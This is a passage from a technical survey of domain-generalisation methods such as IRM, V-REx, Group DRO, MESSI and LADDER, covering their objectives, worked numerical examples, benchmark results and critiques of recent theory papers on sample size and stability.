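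In their version of Colored MNIST, Qiao and Low flip training labels after colouring the digits. Shape therefore predicts the label better than colour at any noise level below 50%, so ERM would learn shape with unlimited data, which it would not do in the original problem. Without noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods. IRM and V-REx did better than ERM at higher noise levels, but ERM memorises there, so these gains don't show that comparing domains was necessary.

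Qiao and Low give a formula for the gradient reversal behind the resistance to wrong labels. For a single example, IRMv1 multiplies the ERM gradient by

1 + 2λ·m·σ(−m)·( m·σ(m) − 1 ), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

At λ = 100 this factor is negative for margins between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training pushes an example in that range back towards a margin of zero. At larger margins the factor exceeds 1, and at a margin of 3 it is about 54. The penalty therefore resists growth in the margin only within this range, and it speeds up memorisation of examples that have passed it. This agrees with Krueger and colleagues' observation that raising the penalty too late does not work. The formula is only a rough guide, because it penalises each example separately, whereas IRMv1 squares an average over a domain.

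Group DRO has no such barrier. It memorised wrong labels more slowly than ERM over 5,000 training steps, but memorised them over 20,000.

On photographs the advantage mostly disappears. Qiao and Low divided Waterbirds and CelebA into two training domains each, one with twice as many examples from the rare groups as the other. The worst-group accuracies were these:

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% flipped | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% flipped |
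|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 61.7% |

Of these methods, V-REx did best with noisy labels, but IRM fell behind ERM on both datasets. When each group was its own domain, V-REx was also two to three points behind ERM at the same noise level. Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need few training steps, so they have less time to memorise. In CelebA, gender may be harder to learn than hair colour. The strength of the spurious correlation also differed by less than two percentage points between the two domains, compared with ten in Colored MNIST.

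### Methods that change more than the penalty

Any objective J(f) can be written in the common form, as the ERM objective Σ_e R_e(f) plus a penalty J(f) − Σ_e R_e(f). The form is informative only if the penalty is a fixed function of the predictor, the user can vary its weight, and training minimises the sum. Several well-known methods fail at least one of these conditions.

Group DRO works by reweighting. After each step it raises the share of the domains with high risk, and it then minimises the reweighted average. With R̄ for the average risk, one can write its target, the highest risk, as

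max_e R_e = R̄ + (max_e R_e − R̄)

which looks like ERM with a penalty on the gap between the worst domain and the average. The weight on that penalty is fixed at 1, however, so there is nothing to tune.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces IRM's penalty with a game between domains, so there is no penalty weight. Each domain has its own classifier, and predictions in every domain use the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own domain. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no domain can lower its risk by changing its classifier alone. If the class of classifiers is closed under addition and scaling, changing one classifier can move the average anywhere in the class. At equilibrium, the average is therefore optimal in every domain, as IRM's constraint requires.

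For example, a single spurious feature might have a best weight of 0.7 in one domain and 0.5 in the other. The weight in the first domain's classifier keeps rising, the weight in the second's keeps falling, and they never settle. But if weights must stay between -1 and 1, the first stops at 1, the second stops at 0, and their average of 0.5 still uses the feature. Limiting the weights violates the closure assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. In experiments on several datasets, Ahuja and colleagues found accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs.

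*Domain-adversarial training*, which the drilling study also tested, trains the representation so that an opponent network cannot tell the domains apart, usually by reversing the sign of the opponent's gradient. With two equally common domains and a perfect opponent, the penalty would be

log 2 − (the opponent's lowest cross-entropy)

With a perfect domain classifier, the adversarial penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions, which is zero if they are identical and log 2 if they never overlap. A real classifier is never perfect, so the penalty's effect on the representation depends on how well the classifier has adapted to the changing features. Unlike the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, this one can still affect the representation when the training risks are zero, because the domains may still be easy to tell apart.

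Gradient-based methods compare the gradients from different domains. *Gradient masking* updates a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in every domain. If the gradients for two parameters are (1, 3) in one domain and (1, −1) in the other, ERM follows the average, (1, 1), while masking follows (1, 0). In general, no objective has these masked updates as its gradient. Cheng's method for language models is similar.

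*Gradient matching* rewards agreement between whole gradients, and here a changed update rule can come close to a penalty. Suppose training takes a step of size η on domain 1 and then on domain 2, or the reverse, with equal probability. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gradients at the start. Up to terms of order η², the average movement is the same as a single step on

R₁ + R₂ − (η/2)·g₁·g₂

so alternating between domains amounts to ERM plus a small reward for aligned gradients, and the step size sets its weight. Fishr, a method that penalises differences between domains in the variance of their gradients, fits the common form directly.

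*Weight averaging* leaves the objective alone. It trains with ERM and uses the average of the parameters from many checkpoints, or from several runs. In one special case this is exactly a penalty. Take a quadratic loss ½h(β − β*)² and let gradient descent start from zero with very small steps, so that β = β*·(1 − e^(−ht)) at time t. If the average gives each moment the weight λ·e^(−λt), the result is

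β*·h / (h + λ)

which is also the minimum of the loss plus weight decay, (λ/2)β². The averages that people use in practice weight late checkpoints equally, and a network's loss is not quadratic, so the correspondence is loose.

These methods are competitive with penalties that compare domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists average accuracies on four DomainBed datasets for the same network. ERM scores 59.8%, CORAL 58.1% and Fishr 60.8%, while SAGM, which changes the optimiser to find flat regions of the loss, scores 61.9%.

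### Invariance without labels

The common form starts from risks computed on labelled data. Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, keep IRM's structure but drop the labels. They maximise the likelihood of the inputs instead of minimising a risk, and require Φ(X) to have the same distribution in every domain.

For Gaussian data with mean zero, this leads to a variant of principal component analysis that considers only directions along which the data have the same variance in both domains, and picks the one with the most variance. In Norman and Meir's example, a stable signal points along (1, 1, 1), and a second signal points along (1, 1, −1) with variance 10 in one domain and 2 in the other. Only directions at right angles to (1, 1, −1) qualify, and the one with the most variance is proportional to (1, 1, 2). It captures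 2.67 of the stable signal's total variance of 3.

For images they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. One part of the compressed code is meant to be stable and the other specific to the domain. They trained it on handwritten digits that had a white square in one of two corners, or that were red in one domain and green in the other. Linear classifiers then showed what each part of the code contained:

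| Part of the code | Digit, squares data | Digit, colours data | Domain, squares data | Domain, colours data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 84.5% | 83.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Domain-specific | 36.2% | 34.5% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy for the digit and 50% for the domain, so the separation is good but not complete. The autoencoder could also redraw a digit from a new domain in the style of a training domain when the square was in a new corner. It failed to do this with blue digits because the blue channel had been empty throughout training.

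Without labels, however, the method cannot check whether a feature's relation to the label changes between domains. In the original Colored MNIST, half of the images are red in every domain, so colour has the same distribution everywhere and passes the method's test. A feature that detects cows fails the test if cows are more common in one country's images than in another's.

### Features that are stable in only some domains

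IRM and V-REx apply their condition to all the training domains at once. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this throws away features that are stable in some of the domains but not in others. Their objective, which they maximise, is

I(Z; Y) − λ·Σ I(Z; D | Y)

Z is the representation, D is the domain, and the sum runs over every pair of domains. The second term measures how much Z reveals about the domain once the label is known. Adding a domain adds pairs whose terms cannot be negative, so the best achievable value cannot rise. If the representation meets the condition exactly, the information it holds about the label cannot rise either.

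The theorem is sound, but losing label information in training is not always bad. Colour in Colored MNIST also carries label information, and the method is meant to discard it. The condition also concerns the distribution of features given the label, while IRM's condition concerns the label given the features.

To test the argument, Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of training domains in a rotated and coloured version of MNIST while keeping the total number of training images fixed. They compared CORAL at several penalty weights with their own method, MESSI:

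| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy with the most domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weight 1 | 72.0% | 69.4% | 2.6 |
| CORAL, weight 100 | 70.1% | 66.5% | 3.6 |
| CORAL, weight 500 | 67.7% | 59.8% | 7.9 |
| MESSI | 75.3% | 73.5% | 1.9 |

The drop grows with the penalty weight, as the theory predicts. But each domain has fewer images as the number of domains rises, which could explain part of the drop, including MESSI's.

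MESSI has six small expert networks and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. The penalty aligns two domains within an expert only to the extent that the router sends both of them there. With the same pretrained network, MESSI averaged 66.2% on four DomainBed datasets, compared with 61.9% for ERM.

Among versions with the same experts, accuracy on PACS was 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all domains, and 90.9% with the full method. Selective alignment without the two penalties that regulate the router scored 89.0%, so it avoided the harm of global alignment but did not improve on using no alignment. The full method took about twelve times as long to train as ERM on a standard network.

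MESSI's objective also has the common form, with a classification loss plus four weighted penalties. The theorem therefore counts against penalties that require agreement everywhere, but not against the common form in general.

### How many domains and how many examples

Most guarantees for these methods, including the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM, assume unlimited data in each domain and specify only the number of domains. Two theory papers from September 2026, by the same researcher, analyse the number of examples.

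Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that with E training domains, the number N of examples per domain has to satisfy

N ≥ A/E + B

where A and B depend on the accuracy required and on the complexity of the classifiers. With the paper's illustrative settings and an error tolerance of 0.1, A is about 921 and B is 50. That would mean 971 examples from a single domain, 142 from each of ten, and never fewer than 50, however many domains there are.

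A minimum sample size of this kind is plausible, since a few examples give little information about how a domain differs from the others. But the proof does not establish one, because it assumes that a single shared classifier fits the training domains at least as well as each domain's own best classifier. This assumption fails if two domains have opposite labels. Each domain can then have a classifier that makes no errors, but any shared classifier is wrong half the time on average, however much data there is. If one classifier is best in every domain, the assumption holds, but the quantity the theorem bounds is then never above zero, so no minimum sample size follows.

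Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, claims that a stronger penalty can make up for scarce data. The penalty here is the squared norm of the predictor, as in weight decay. The result concerns *stability*, defined as the most that a fixed predictor's average training loss can change when another domain replaces one of the training domains. The claimed limit on it is

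β ≤ c/(λ·E·N) + β*

where c is a constant and β* is the smallest value that any predictor achieves. With half as many examples, doubling λ would keep the first term the same. The gap between training and test error is then supposed to be at most

β·√( ln(1/δ) / (2EN) ) + (a term for the distance between training and test domains)

with probability 1 − δ.

The first part of this limit is too small. Suppose the loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are 100 domains with 100 examples each. Replacing one domain changes the average loss by at most 0.01, so β is 0.01. The formula then implies that the training average exceeds the true average by more than 0.00015 in at most 1% of samples. But the standard deviation of an average over 10,000 such losses is 0.005, so the training average exceeds the true average by that much almost half the time.

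Even if the rest were correct, the distance term would still be a problem. For a loss between 0 and 1, it can be as large as 2.35, while the error cannot exceed 1. No penalty on the norm reduces it, and estimating it requires data from the test domain.

### Reweighting domain-specific rules

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, question whether one stable rule should be the goal at all. They assume that the relation between stable features and label itself changes from domain to domain, and that domains with a similar "style" (background, lighting, type of sensor) have similar relations. Their method, LADDER, works in four steps:

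1. Train one part of the representation to predict the label and another to capture the style, then freeze both.
2. Fit a separate classifier for each training domain.
3. Compare the distribution of styles in the new domain with that in each training domain, which gives a distance d_e.
4. Average the classifiers' logits with weights proportional to e^(−d_e/τ), where τ sets how sharply the weights favour near domains.

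Suppose the right rule depends on a number c, which is 0 in one training domain, 1 in the other and 0.8 in the new domain. If the style distances are 0.8 and 0.2 and τ is 0.6, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the combined rule corresponds to c = 0.73. It misses the target by 0.07, while a fixed compromise at c = 0.5 misses by 0.3. This gain depends on the new domain lying between the training domains, because an average of the two rules cannot reach a value such as c = 1.5.

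Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images (FMoW) and wildlife photographs (iWildCam). The results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Satellite images, accuracy | Satellite images, worst region | Wildlife, accuracy | Wildlife, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 30.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 29.1% | 34.6% | 6.2% |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7% | 30.5% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
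| LADDER | 50.2% | 31.5% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

On the satellite images, equal weights already give most of the improvement, so separate classifiers and averaging matter more than finding the nearest domain. On the wildlife photographs, the weights add 17 points of accuracy, but macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, is almost the same as for ERM. LADDER may be learning mainly which species are common at places that look alike. An invariant predictor would not learn this useful information, but the benefit is narrower than it appears from accuracy alone.

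LADDER also uses more information than IRM, because it needs a set of unlabelled images from the new domain before it can make predictions, although it does not update the network with them. ARM-CML, an older method that also uses such images, scored 54.1% on the wildlife photographs, with a macro F1 of 14.7%. The results are a good argument for using unlabelled data where it exists. They are weaker evidence about what to do without it. In that setting, ERM and IRM were level on one dataset and ERM was ahead on the other.

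### Uses of the common form

The best argument for the common form is that it is practical. It let Gagnon-Audet and colleagues apply methods developed for images to time series and tune them all in the same way. Setting the penalty weight to zero also gives a control trained without the penalty, using the same network and code. Newer methods such as LADDER benefit too. LADDER trains its representation with a classification loss and four weighted terms, so researchers can remove one term and measure the effect.

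This uniformity makes experiments easier to run and check, but equal weights don't mean equally strong penalties. With every margin at 10, an IRMv1 weight of 100,000 adds only 0.02 per domain to the objective, and its gradient pushes the margins higher. Raising the weight further at that point mainly makes the network more confident in the features it already uses. Published comparisons would be easier to interpret if they also reported the size of the penalty at the end of plain training.
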